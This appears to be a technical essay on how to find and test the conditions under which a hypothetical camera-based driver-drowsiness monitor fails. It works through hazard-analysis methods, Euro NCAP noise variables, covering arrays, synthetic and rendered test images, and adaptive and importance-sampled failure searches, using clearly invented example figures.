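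Some combinations of levels can't occur. If light has three levels (night, hazy sun, full sun) and the sun has three directions, the nine combinations shrink to seven, because the sun's direction makes no difference at night. It is safer to remove only physically impossible combinations, since unlikely ones can still occur. For example, a driver whose only prescription glasses are dark sunglasses may well wear them at night.

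Severity depends on how a function fails. The hazard analysis in *SaSeVAL* (2021), for example, rates functions for eight failure modes, including no action, unintended action and action that comes too late. For a drowsiness monitor, a missed warning is far worse than an unnecessary one, so a condition that causes misses ranks above an equally common one that causes false alerts.

Multiplying the exposures of two conditions gives the wrong exposure for their combination if the conditions are correlated. Suppose 20% of the invented monitor's drowsiness events happen in bright sun and, as before, 2% happen behind blocking sunglasses. Drivers put on sunglasses because of the sun, so suppose they wear blocking ones in 9% of the events in bright sun and 0.25% of the others (also invented). The combination then makes up 1.8% of all events, four and a half times the 0.4% found by multiplying.

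The ranking should determine which conditions to test first and how thoroughly, but a low rank is a poor reason to drop a condition. For example, drivers with unusually narrow eyes may account for little of the whole fleet's exposure, but the condition is present on every trip they take.

### ISO 21448's four groups of scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether anyone knows about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Patel and colleagues give the standard's numbering:

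| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 2 | Area 1 |
| Unknown | Area 3 | Area 4 |

Listing conditions and then testing them shrinks the two unknown areas. A hazardous scenario moves from area 3 to area 2, and a harmless one moves from area 4 to area 1. Area 2 therefore grows as testers find more failures, and it shrinks only when engineers change the system or restrict its use.

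"Unknown" covers three situations, according to Adee (2023), in *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*. Engineers may have listed a condition without knowing how the system responds to it. They may know several conditions but not what happens when these occur together. Or nobody may have thought of the condition. A list with a good test plan can deal with the first two, but it helps with the third only if the method of making the list prompts people to think of new conditions.

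A list can miss conditions. Adee gives the example of Volvo's system for detecting large animals, which failed on kangaroos in Australia because they move irregularly. Lists also go out of date. Adee points out that e-scooters were not in road traffic a decade earlier, and before 2020 few engineers in Europe would have put face masks near the top of a list for driver monitors.

### Where the factors come from

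The physics of the sensor is the easiest source to use. An engineer can follow the light from the LED through the spectacle lens to the eye, then back through the lens and into the camera, and ask at each point what could weaken it or add to it. This identifies lens transmittance, seat distance, sunlight and infrared-absorbing eyeliner as conditions to test, without any recordings. It doesn't show which cues the classifier has learned or how the decision step counts images.

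Guide-word analysis, or HAZOP (hazard and operability study), is a more systematic way to look for deviations. It dates from the 1970s and is common in the process industries, as *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) explains. Analysts combine each parameter of a system with short words such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse" and ask what each combination could mean. In a chemical plant, "less" and "flow" might suggest a blocked pipe.

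In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the method to computer vision. They followed the flow of information from light sources through a medium, such as air, to objects, the camera and the algorithm. This gave seven "locations" with 52 parameters in all. Pairing each parameter with each of 17 guide words produced 884 combinations, and at least three of them worked through each location. After a year they had 947 meaningful entries, more than the number of combinations because one combination can have several meanings.

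The table combines two neighbouring entries from the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* into one row for the invented monitor. Both entries have the same location, guide word and parameter.

| | General checklist | Driver monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Medium | Spectacle lens |
| Guide word and parameter | Less transparency | Less transparency at the camera's wavelength |
| Meaning | The medium is optically thicker than expected | The lens blocks near-infrared light |
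| Consequence | Less light passes and contrast falls | The closed lid hardly shows, but reflections of the LEDs do |
| Hazard | Mismatches, underexposure | The classifier takes reflections for open eyes, and no warning sounds |
| Test to add | | Three-second eye closures behind such lenses |

The general entry describes a darker medium, but somebody has to think of a spectacle lens. Other entries apply to the monitor almost unchanged, such as the one on an ageing light source, which covers the dimming LED. Others are useless here, such as the one on the relativistic effects of a fast-moving lamp, and a few contain only the word "missing".

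Six experts tried out the checklist on stereo vision, which estimates distance by comparing images from two cameras. They judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant, 552 not applicable and 106 impossible to decide from the images. They then searched three popular test datasets for the 289 hazards. KITTI contained the most, with 76 (26%), and the other two contained 57 and 34. The datasets largely lacked effects from several interacting light sources, from the medium and from the sensor.

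Zendel and colleagues also checked whether the listed hazards are difficult. They compared the error rates of six stereo algorithms inside the image areas that the experts had marked with those across the whole image. In all 18 combinations of algorithm and dataset, the rate inside the marked areas was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate for the whole image. Randomly placed areas of similar size gave about the same results as the whole image, so the size of the areas doesn't explain the difference. The figures for KITTI are the least reliable, because reflections and dark surfaces also disturbed the laser scanner that supplied the correct distances.

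This is good evidence that the checklist finds hard cases. We can learn little from it about how many the checklist misses, because the experts searched only for hazards on the list. The checklist has also been useful for building test data. The work described in *test data for dependable computer vision applications* led to WildDash, a dataset of road scenes chosen for their hazards.

The quality of a guide-word analysis depends on the people who do it. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* notes that no systematic method exists for adapting the guide words to a new field, and that the work becomes unmanageable when analysts consider too many deviations. The analysis also mostly examines one deviation at a time, although the guide word "as well as" can lead analysts to consider some combinations.

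System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with the losses to avoid. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback, then look for unsafe commands and for reasons a controller might issue them. In an example that Adee takes from ISO 21448, an automated motorway pilot fails to brake because it wrongly determines that no collision is imminent, perhaps because a sensor is blocked or a message arrives late.

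For the driver monitor, the unsafe action would be failing to warn a sleeping driver. Tracing its causes leads to the sunglasses and also to a decision step that resets its count too easily, which a study of the optics or a checklist of visual hazards would probably miss. The drawback is a long list of causes. The University of York cites one STPA that identified more than 1,000 unique causal factors. Adee adds that STPA relies on expert knowledge and cannot represent a condition that causes a failure only some of the time.

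An ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them, for example that sunglasses are eyewear, that eyewear covers the eyes, and that only eyewear has a lens transmittance. Software can use it to generate combinations of conditions and discard impossible ones, such as a bare face with a dark lens. An ontology helps organise conditions more than find them, because the software can't generate combinations that include something nobody has entered, such as a kangaroo.

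A Bayesian network adds probabilities. It is a diagram in which arrows lead from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each effect. In Adee's approach, experts draw the arrows and recorded data fill in the tables. A small network for the invented monitor could have arrows from bright sun to sunglasses and from both to a missed event. The probability of all three together is then

P(sun, glasses, miss) = P(sun) · P(glasses | sun) · P(miss | sun, glasses)

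where the bar means "given". Such a network can separate a real cause from a condition that merely accompanies it. Suppose the monitor has the same miss rates as before, 40% behind blocking sunglasses and 1% otherwise, whatever the light. With the invented exposures from above, it misses 4.5% of all events in bright sun and 1.1% of the others. The sun seems to quadruple the miss rate although it has no effect of its own. Comparing bright sun with other light, separately for drivers with and without the sunglasses, exposes the mistake, because the miss rate in each group then stays the same.

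This works only if the network includes the sunglasses. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021) therefore use a statistical test to select scenes from recorded lidar data. Experts then inspect these scenes for conditions the network lacks. In Adee's thesis, this led to adding traffic density to a network that already included occlusion, reflections and weather.

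Conditions taken from past incidents are known to occur and to matter. Incidents often involve several conditions at once. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) emphasises this with the example of a camera that failed to recognise a white truck. White paint alone is hardly a problem, but it can be against a bright background. Incidents reveal a condition only after it has caused trouble, and many missed cases of drowsiness leave no record because the driver wakes up in time. For driver monitors, owner's manuals partly fill this gap, since manufacturers name conditions there that may never have appeared in a crash report.

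No single source covers all the conditions to test for the monitor. Physics and the visual checklist would reveal the blocking lens, STPA would reveal the faulty count, and an incident report might reveal the phone held in front of the windscreen.

### Euro NCAP's noise variables

A driver-monitoring team can start with the "noise variables" listed in the July 2026 version of Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026). These are driver, occlusion and behaviour factors that a monitor has to handle.

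| Noise variable | Range or cases |
|---|---|
| Age | 16–18 to 80 years |
| Sex | Male, female |
| Stature | Small woman (5th percentile) to large man (95th), in all suitable seat positions |
| Skin | Fitzpatrick types 1 to 6, from lightest to darkest |
| Lid opening | 6 to 12 mm |
| Light | 1 to 100,000 lux |
| Eyewear | Clear lenses that transmit more than 70%, including thick rims; sunglasses that transmit less than 15% |
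| Facial hair | Under 20 mm; over 150 mm |
| Hand | One hand at the top of the wheel |
| Face and head | Mask; hat or cap; long hair over the eyes |
| Make-up | Thick eyelash make-up |
| Behaviour | Talking |

To earn points, a manufacturer has to cover the whole range of each variable. The exceptions are dark sunglasses, the hand, hats, hair over the eyes and make-up, where a monitor that stops working may inform the driver instead. Eating, laughing, singing, smoking, sneezing and rubbing the eyes are also on the list, but they have no performance requirement, and the manufacturer only has to describe whether and how they affect the monitor.

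The eyewear entry is well designed because it specifies transmittance at the camera's wavelength, but it omits lenses that transmit between 15% and 70%, including many light tints. This gap is wide because light from the LEDs passes through the lens twice. A lens that transmits 70% returns at most 49% of the light (0.7²) to the camera, and one that transmits 15% returns about 2%. The list also omits beards between 20 and 150 millimetres, though they are less likely to matter for eye closure.

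The make-up entry, by contrast, doesn't specify wavelength, which matters for mascara as well as eyeliner. The skin scale has a similar weakness, because it classifies skin by how it reacts to sunlight rather than by how much near-infrared light it reflects.

The light entry specifies an amount but not a direction or rate of change. A monitor that works in a steady 100,000 lux may fail when the same sunlight comes from one side or flickers through a row of trees. The list also omits squinting, as well as other infrared devices in the car and piercings, both of which Nissan's manual mentions. It leaves out conditions of the camera itself, such as a thumbprint on the lens or an ageing LED. ISO 21448 lists another, noisy sensor output caused by vibration at the mounting point, which is worth considering for a camera on a steering column.

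### Working through 432 combinations

The noise variables are ranges, so a tester still has to choose levels. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025), the October 2025 version, does this for the occlusion factors:

- light: below 1 lux, 1 to 20,000 lux, above 20,000 lux
- eyewear: none, clear (over 70%), blocking (under 15%)
- facial hair: none, short, long
- hand: not blocking the camera, blocking it
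- facial occlusion: none, mask, hat, long hair
- eye make-up: none or light, heavy

That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 432 combinations. At ten minutes each (an invented figure), one volunteer would need 72 hours. Adding three lid openings and three groups of skin types would raise the number of combinations to 3,888. The guidance avoids this problem by giving test counts only for individual levels.

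The number of combinations also depends on how the tester defines the factors. The guidance treats mask, hat and long hair as alternatives, so a driver who wears both a mask and a hat doesn't fit any of the 432 combinations. Making them three separate yes-or-no factors would include this driver and double the total to 864. *M³-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, also argues that the choice of factors determines what a coverage guarantee means.

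A covering array is a much shorter set of tests that still includes every combination of levels for any *t* factors. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) calls *t* the strength of the array. With *t* = 2, every level of each factor must appear with every level of every other factor in at least one test. The four facial occlusions and three light levels form 12 pairs, and each test can contain only one of them, so the array needs at least 12 tests. With *t* = 3, the four facial occlusions and two of the three-level factors require at least 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 tests.

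For pairs, 12 tests are also sufficient, as this array demonstrates:

| Test | Facial occlusion | Light (lux) | Eyewear | Facial hair | Hand blocks camera | Heavy make-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Below 1 | None | None | No | No |
| 2 | None | 1–20,000 | Clear | Short | Yes | No |
| 3 | None | Above 20,000 | Blocking | Long | No | Yes |
| 4 | Mask | Below 1 | Clear | Long | Yes | Yes |
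| 5 | Mask | 1–20,000 | Blocking | None | No | Yes |
| 6 | Mask | Above 20,000 | None | Short | Yes | No |
| 7 | Hat | Below 1 | Blocking | Short | No | Yes |
| 8 | Hat | 1–20,000 | None | Long | Yes | No |
| 9 | Hat | Above 20,000 | Clear | None | No | No |
| 10 | Long hair | Below 1 | None | Short | No | Yes |
| 11 | Long hair | 1–20,000 | Clear | Long | No | No |
| 12 | Long hair | Above 20,000 | Blocking | None | Yes | No |

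The table includes all 119 pairs of levels from the six factors, but not all 439 triples. Each test contains 20 triples, so the 12 tests cover at most 240 and leave at least 199 untested.

One of the missing triples is bright sun, clear glasses and heavy make-up. Suppose, using invented figures, that each leaves 65% of the contrast between lid and eyeball, and that the classifier needs 30%, as before. Any two together leave 42%, which is enough, but all three leave 27%, so the monitor fails. The failure affects 24 of the 432 combinations, but none of the 12 tests. Test 9 comes closest, with bright sun and clear glasses but no heavy make-up. An array of strength 3 would have to include the triple.

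A less obvious problem with the array is that tests 3, 5, 7 and 12 use blocking sunglasses, and the invented monitor often fails behind those regardless of the other conditions. A tester therefore can't learn anything about the other levels in test 3 from a failure there. Yet test 3 is the only one that combines bright sun with an otherwise uncovered face, which must be among the most common conditions on the road. It is better to test blocking sunglasses separately and build the array from the remaining levels. That array still needs at least 12 tests, because the number of facial occlusions and light levels hasn't changed.

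### Does combinatorial coverage work for learned models?

The argument for using covering arrays comes from testing ordinary software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* cites empirical studies which found that tests of two- to four-way combinations can find more than 90% of software failures. A typical bug is in code that runs only when two or three inputs have particular values, so a test that supplies those values triggers it reliably.

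A neural network has no such branches for sunglasses or make-up. Its errors depend on pixels, which the listed factors describe only roughly. Two drivers may both wear clear glasses, in the same light and with the same hair, while the LEDs reflect into the camera from only one pair. Within a single combination of factors, the monitor therefore often fails on some events and not others. If it misses 40% of events in some combination, a single test of that combination passes 60% of the time. An array with one trial per row can then miss even a two-factor failure whose combination it includes.

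There is little direct evidence, and it is mixed. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) reports Li and colleagues' claim that coverage is not correlated with a network's errors on natural inputs. The paper's own experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, found a correlation, which refutes the claim in its general form. But digits are small, clean images, and a correlation on them doesn't show that an array of driving conditions would find most failures of a driver monitor.

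People disagree partly because they cover different things. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), one method covers combinations of active neurons, another covers combinations of labels, and a third covers regions of a compressed representation learned by a second network. *M³-Test* cites an evaluation in which higher neuron coverage did not correspond to greater success at finding defects. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) objects that methods combining neuron coverage with combinatorial testing don't account for the statistical nature of a network's outputs. Arrays of operating conditions don't involve neurons, so neither objection rules them out, though the statistical one partly applies to them.

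*TestifAI* (2026) raises the more relevant concern that combinatorial methods aim for varied tests without modelling how the factors interact, and assume that most failures involve only a few factors. That assumption is doubtful for disturbances that reduce the same image contrast, like the sun, glasses and make-up above. Each additional factor reduces the contrast a little more, so there is no particular reason to expect failures to involve only two or three factors.

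Coverage also measures only whether a combination appears, not how often. A training set can contain every pair of conditions and still include some pairs too rarely for the network to learn from. *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study with several classical learning algorithms, found that unevenly distributed data could raise or lower performance, and that adding more data didn't necessarily correct the effect.

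*M³-Test* judges a reduced set of tests by comparing the failures it finds with those the complete set finds. A team could do the same for its own system by running all 432 combinations once, perhaps partly with simulated images, and counting how many of the failures its 12 tests would have caught. The result might not hold for the next version of the model, but it would be better evidence than the coverage figure.

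Covering arrays usually supplement other tests, such as random sampling, because each method can miss combinations that the other includes. Twelve combinations drawn at random from the 432 have about a 50% chance of including the failure with sun, glasses and make-up, which the array misses. But they also have a 35% chance of leaving out any given pair of light level and facial occlusion, such as a masked driver in the dark. Forty random draws would include the three-factor failure about 90% of the time, and adding the array would take only 12 more tests.

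## Producing test inputs and locating the edge of a failure region

Testing a listed condition requires inputs that contain it. For the hypothetical driver monitor, these are images of closed eyes behind a particular lens or in a particular light. Testers can film people, alter existing images, render a virtual cabin, or use a generative model to make or edit images. If they can vary the condition gradually, they can also look for the point where the monitor starts to fail.

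### Four sources of test images

| Source | Cost | Control | Realism | Checking the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged recording | High for every new level | Limited by props, people and weather | Real optics, acted behaviour | A second camera that can see the eye |
| Altered real image | Very low per image | Exact and graded | Good if the alteration follows the physics | Carries over from the original, unless the change hides the eye |
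| Rendered simulation | High to build, low per image | Exact, including geometry | Depends on the models of skin, lens and sensor | The program knows it, but the eye must be visible |
| Generated or edited image | Low per image, plus checking | Loose | Often looks real, but the optics may be wrong | People or a second model must inspect the result |

Staged recordings are the most trustworthy source, because the real camera records real light through a physical lens. But each level needs its own prop, and the label can be uncertain. When a driver is asked to close her eyes behind a blocking lens, the monitor's images can't show whether she did so on cue. A small second camera that looks past the edge of the lens can record when her eyes close.

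Sunlight is hard to reproduce in a test. Lux measures light as the human eye perceives it, and white LED lamps emit almost no near-infrared. If the driver monitor's camera has a filter that blocks visible light, a lamp that delivers 50,000 lux to the driver's face barely affects the image, while sunlight of 50,000 lux may wash it out. Halogen lamps come closer to sunlight. *Worsening Perception* (2021) notes that testers also can't schedule real weather.

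*Embodied Visual Perception for Driver Fatigue Monitoring Systems* (2026) tested a driver fatigue monitor with replayed cabin video, bench tests and road drives. The bench tests, which included sunglasses and masks, revealed no significant defects. On the road, the monitor made occasional errors at tunnel entrances and exits and in strong direct sun. A separate test of the perception models used about 20,000 images of only two men.

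Digitally altering an image takes little effort, but a simple alteration can make a condition look easier than it is. Suppose a patch of eyelid sends 400 photons to a pixel, with noise of about 20, or 5% (all numbers are invented). A tinted lens that passes half the light in each direction leaves 100 photons, with noise of about 10, or 10%. Darkening the original image to a quarter of its brightness also gives a value of 100, but it reduces the noise to 5, half that of a real image. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 8.7 corrects this, because √(5² + 8.7²) is about 10.

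*Worsening Perception* adds simulated weather to an autonomous racing car's camera images in under 8 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a moving vehicle. The method is designed to reproduce the effect of weather on the perception software, not to look convincing to people.

A renderer lets the tester position the sun, the lens and the eyelid exactly, but the images are only as realistic as the models of those objects. For the invented monitor, those models would need to capture how skin, irises and lens coatings reflect near-infrared light. Practitioners who took part in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said that simulation differs from reality in sensor behaviour, materials and reflections, among other ways. A simulator good enough for testing a car's planning software may therefore be unsuitable for testing its perception.

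Generative models can produce convincing pictures without a detailed physical model, but they can make the original label wrong. If a tester asks one to put sunglasses on a sleeping driver, it may paint open eyes behind the lenses. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) dealt with the same problem in pictures of everyday objects, where adding heavy snow or fog sometimes made the labelled object unrecognisable.

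The researchers compared two automatic filters on images that people had labelled. A filter based on CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text, removed 90% of the wrong images but also 36% of the good ones. Their own filter, which combined text matching with a comparison to the unaltered picture, removed 88% of the wrong images and only 12% of the good ones. In a user study, about 1% of the images in the finished collection showed the wrong thing.

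The CLIP filter discarded some good images, mostly hard ones, so the classifier under test seemed to perform better than it did. A team that uses a network to filter its generated eye images risks the same mistake, because the filter may reject the images that the monitor would misread.

All the artificial sources allow testers to compare the same scene with and without the condition. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark for simulated driving, pairs each altered route with an ordinary one in the same place with the same traffic. The comparison is only approximate with volunteers, because they don't close their eyes in exactly the same way each time.

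### ImageNet-C and what has changed since

The historical model for graded alterations is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from a large collection of labelled photographs. They applied 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and compression, at five levels of severity each. For a corruption *c*, they add up a classifier's error rates *E* at the five severities *s* and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network:

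CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The division stops hard corruptions from dominating the overall score, which is the average of the 15 values. The newer network ResNet-50 scored 76.7%. On clean photographs its error rate was 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, a ratio of 55%, so its advantage over AlexNet was smaller on corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculated a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error rate first. It showed almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet.

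The score is useful for comparing classifiers but doesn't show where a failure region begins. Suppose one classifier has error rates of 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 60% at the five severities, and another has 20% at all of them. Both sets of error rates add up to 100%, so the classifiers get the same score. If the maximum acceptable error rate is 25%, the first has a failure region at severity 5 and the second has none.

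*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that ImageNet-C no longer tests how models handle unfamiliar images, because models now learn from huge collections of web pictures that already contain noise, blur and compression. Its replacement benchmark uses six deliberately artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. The researchers also tested 19 people in 11,400 trials, and the best models matched or outperformed the best participants.

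Mosaics are not an operating condition, so this benchmark provides little evidence about any particular failure region. But its criticism also applies to driver monitors. Developers often add artificial blur to their training images. If testers use the same blur function, a good result may show only that the network has learned to handle that function.

Dünkel and colleagues replaced the five fixed levels with a continuous scale. They trained small add-ons to an image generator, each of which lets the tester gradually increase one change, such as snow or a painted style. For each picture, they recorded the failure point, which is the lowest setting at which the classifier gets it wrong. Failures accumulated gradually as snow increased, while most failures under a cartoon style occurred at about the same setting. The ranking of classifiers could also change as the setting increased. One classifier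 outperformed its rivals on a weak painted style but did worse than them on a strong one.

Neither kind of scale has physical units. "Fog, severity 3" doesn't specify a visibility in metres, so an edge found on that scale can't go into an operational design domain until somebody has measured the equivalent visibility.

### Do synthetic failures recur on real images?

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on the same collection of ordinary street images. They measured each network's performance on artificially corrupted versions of such images and on real photographs taken at night or in rain, snow or fog, then calculated the correlation between the two scores across networks.

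| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All adverse conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, probably because ImageNet-C's fog is a random cloud pattern laid over the whole picture, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. The low value for night is also unsurprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

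Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing networks, which is reasonable for the average and for snow. But the correlation measures only whether networks that do well on one set also do well on the other. It doesn't show whether a network fails on the same scenes or at the same rate, so it can't locate the edge of a single network's failure region.

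Error rates on generated and real images can differ even when the images look alike. Dünkel and colleagues compared their generated weather with real photographs of the same object types in bad weather. Accuracy on the generated images stayed at about 95% up to a setting of 1.5 and started to fall at 2.0, most of all in fog, but it was higher than on the real photographs at every setting. They attribute the gap to other flaws in the real photographs, such as noise and poor image quality, though the generated weather may also have been too mild.

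*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes how a simulator gives false confidence if it is less demanding than reality, and false alarms if it causes failures that wouldn't occur on the road. It cites earlier work in which simulated failures recurred only partly on physical vehicles, and in which different simulators gave different results for the same system. Of the 235 studies reviewed, only 61 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as both image quality and driving behaviour. Most of this research therefore can't show whether more realistic images lead to more accurate test results.

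A team can measure both risks for its own system by restaging a sample of the synthetic tests with real people. In an invented example, the monitor fails 32 of the 432 rendered combinations of conditions from the previous section and passes the other 400. The team restages 20 of the failures, and 14 recur. It also restages 20 of the passes, and the monitor fails one. At those rates, about 22 of the 32 rendered failures would recur with real people, and the monitor would also fail about 20 of the 400 combinations it passed when they were rendered. The rendered tests would therefore have found only about half of the real failures. This estimate is very rough because it relies on one failure in 20, but the team couldn't make it without restaging some of the passes.

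### Sweeping one factor

Light from 1 to 100,000 lux spans five powers of ten. If the monitor meets its miss-rate limit at 1 lux and fails at 100,000, the tester can narrow the range by repeatedly testing the middle and keeping the half that contains the edge. The middle is the midpoint of the exponents, so the first test is at 10^2.5, or about 316 lux. Halving the plain lux values would put the first test at 50,000 and resolve the dark end very poorly.

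If the edge lies at 22,000 lux (an invented figure), the steps are:

| Step | Light tested (lux) | Result | Remaining range (lux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 316 | Pass | 316 to 100,000 |
| 2 | 5,620 | Pass | 5,620 to 100,000 |
| 3 | 23,700 | Fail | 5,620 to 23,700 |
| 4 | 11,500 | Pass | 11,500 to 23,700 |
| 5 | 16,500 | Pass | 16,500 to 23,700 |
| 6 | 19,800 | Pass | 19,800 to 23,700 |

Halving the range of five powers of ten six times on a log scale locates the edge to within a factor of 10^(5/64), or about 1.2. This takes eight test points, including the two ends. A sweep evenly spaced on the same scale would need 65 points for the same precision.

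Each result needs enough trials, because one wrong result confines every later step to the wrong half of the range. If each of the six results has a 10% chance of being wrong, all six are right only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Mistakes are most likely near the edge, where the true miss rate is close to the limit. It therefore helps to fit a smooth curve to the miss rates at all the tested points instead of relying on a sequence of passes and fails.

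Halving also assumes a single edge. Suppose the monitor also fails below 4 lux, because the camera raises its gain in the dark and the LEDs then overexpose a nearby face. A tester who thinks of darkness as the easy case may skip the test at 1 lux. The six halvings give the same results as before, and the tester reports that the monitor works at every level up to 19,800 lux, although the lowest level tested was 316 lux. A tester who tests both ends finds that the monitor fails at both, and has no rule for choosing which half to search.

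A coarse sweep solves this. Tests at 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 lux would show a change between 1 and 10 and another between 10,000 and 100,000. Halving each of these gaps four times locates both edges to within a factor of 1.15, for a total of 14 test points. The sweep can still miss a narrow failure band. If the monitor fails only between 200 and 500 lux, where the camera changes its exposure mode, it passes the tests at both 100 and 1,000 lux.

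### Mapping several factors

With two factors, such as light and lens transmittance, the edge is a curve. The simplest way to trace it is to repeat the one-factor search for each of ten lenses, which takes 80 test points if the failure region has a single edge for each lens.

A grid needs no such assumption, but it grows with every added factor, as the 432 combinations did. It also repeats the same values of each factor, so if only light matters, a three-factor grid with ten levels per factor uses 1,000 points to test only ten light levels.

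Random sampling avoids this repetition because nearly every test uses a new value of every factor. Its precision also doesn't depend on the number of factors. If a failure region fills 1% of the range of settings, 300 random points have a 95% chance of hitting it at least once, whether there are two factors or ten. But on average only three of those points land inside the region, too few to show much about its shape.

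An adaptive search uses earlier results to choose the next test. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts the outcome at untested settings. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that nearby settings give similar results. The assumed correlation between results at two settings a distance *d* apart is e^(−d/ℓ), so with a larger ℓ, each result influences predictions at more distant settings. For every setting, the surrogate gives a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty.

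The search repeats the following steps:

1. Fit the surrogate to all results so far.
2. Pick a setting where the surrogate is very uncertain, to look for unknown failure regions.
3. Pick a second one where the predicted probability of failure is close to 50%, to sharpen the edge.
4. Pick a third inside a predicted failure region, favouring settings that are common in operation.
5. Run the real system at all three settings and add the results.

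Early on, the search also favours common settings in steps 2 and 3, but this preference fades as it continues.

Moss and colleagues compared the adaptive search with simpler ways of choosing test points, using artificial problems whose true failure probability they knew. On a problem with two square failure regions, the estimated failure probability after 999 tests was off by 26% with a grid, 17% with random points and 0.7% with the adaptive search. On another problem, with three rounded regions, the grid was off by only 0.3% and the adaptive search by 0.1%. An adaptive search is therefore most useful when few tests can be run and the shape of the failure region might make a grid inaccurate.

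For the invented monitor, the method suits light, seat distance and lens transmittance. It suits "mask, hat or long hair" less well because these are categories with no natural distance between them, though a tester could run a separate search for each. As with covering arrays, each setting would need several trials.

### Searching for a single failure

Moss and colleagues distinguish three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Engineers looking for something to fix need one of the first two, while anyone judging whether the system is acceptable needs the third.

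Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure and is especially useful when a failure builds up over time. In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) applied it to software that detects vehicles in lidar data, tracks them and predicts their paths. They added simulated rain to 123 real driving scenes, each 20 seconds long and recorded in clear weather. At each time step, the search chose a rain rate and a random pattern of missing, shifted and stray lidar points. A failure was a lost track, a position error above 2 metres, or a predicted path that ended more than 15 metres from the true one.

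The search works like a game-playing program that explores sequences of moves. It receives a reward *R* after each step:

- R = 0 if the perception system has failed
- R = log p(a) if the scene continues, where p(a) is the probability of the disturbance *a*
- R = −α if the scene ends without a failure, where α is a large penalty

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable sequence of disturbances that causes a failure gets the highest total. Without the logarithm term, the search could delete every point on a car and count the missed car as a failure.

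Each search ran for up to 2,000 iterations per scene and took 90 minutes on average. In rain of 20 to 40 millimetres per hour, the search found a failure in 51.2% of the scenes (63 of 123), compared with 25.1% for random sampling with the same number of iterations. In rain of 5 to 15 millimetres per hour, the search found a failure in 31.7% of the scenes and random sampling in 22.1%.

A third method, which removes the points that matter most to the detector, succeeded in 69.1% of scenes, but with disturbances that are unlikely in real rain. In a demonstration on a single car, it removed 112 points and the detector missed the car. Adaptive stress testing removed 15 points at one moment, and the detector's estimate of the car's heading flipped by almost 180 degrees. The second failure is more useful to an engineer because it required removing far fewer points.

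Each percentage is the share of scenes in which at least one of up to 2,000 attempts caused a failure, not the failure rate in rain. If only one random rain pattern in 5,000 caused a failure, random sampling would still find a failure in about a third of the scenes.

### Estimating the size of a failure region

A search that concentrates on failures produces far more of them than ordinary operation would. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each result a weight. Let *p(x)* be the probability of setting *x* in operation and *q(x)* the probability with which the tester chose it. Let *f(x)* be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. After *n* tests, the estimated failure probability is

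P = (1/n) · Σ f(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

For the invented monitor, 2% of drowsiness events in operation happen behind blocking sunglasses. Suppose a tester runs 200 tests, 100 of them with these sunglasses, and observes 40 misses in those 100 tests and one miss in the other 100. The raw miss rate is 20.5%. Each miss behind sunglasses gets a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and the other miss gets a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The weighted estimate is (40 × 0.04 + 1.96)/200 = 1.78%, the same overall miss rate as in the first section.

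The single miss without sunglasses contributes more to the estimated overall miss rate than the other 40 misses together. With two such misses instead of one, the estimate would rise to 2.76%. Concentrating tests on a known failure region therefore gives a precise miss rate for that region, but can leave the overall rate very uncertain.

The formula works only if the tester gives every setting where the model can fail some chance of selection. If no test includes a masked driver, the sum leaves out failures on masked drivers, and the result shows no sign of the omission. The tester must also know *p*. If sunglasses account for 4% of events instead of 2%, the same 41 misses give an estimate of 2.56%.

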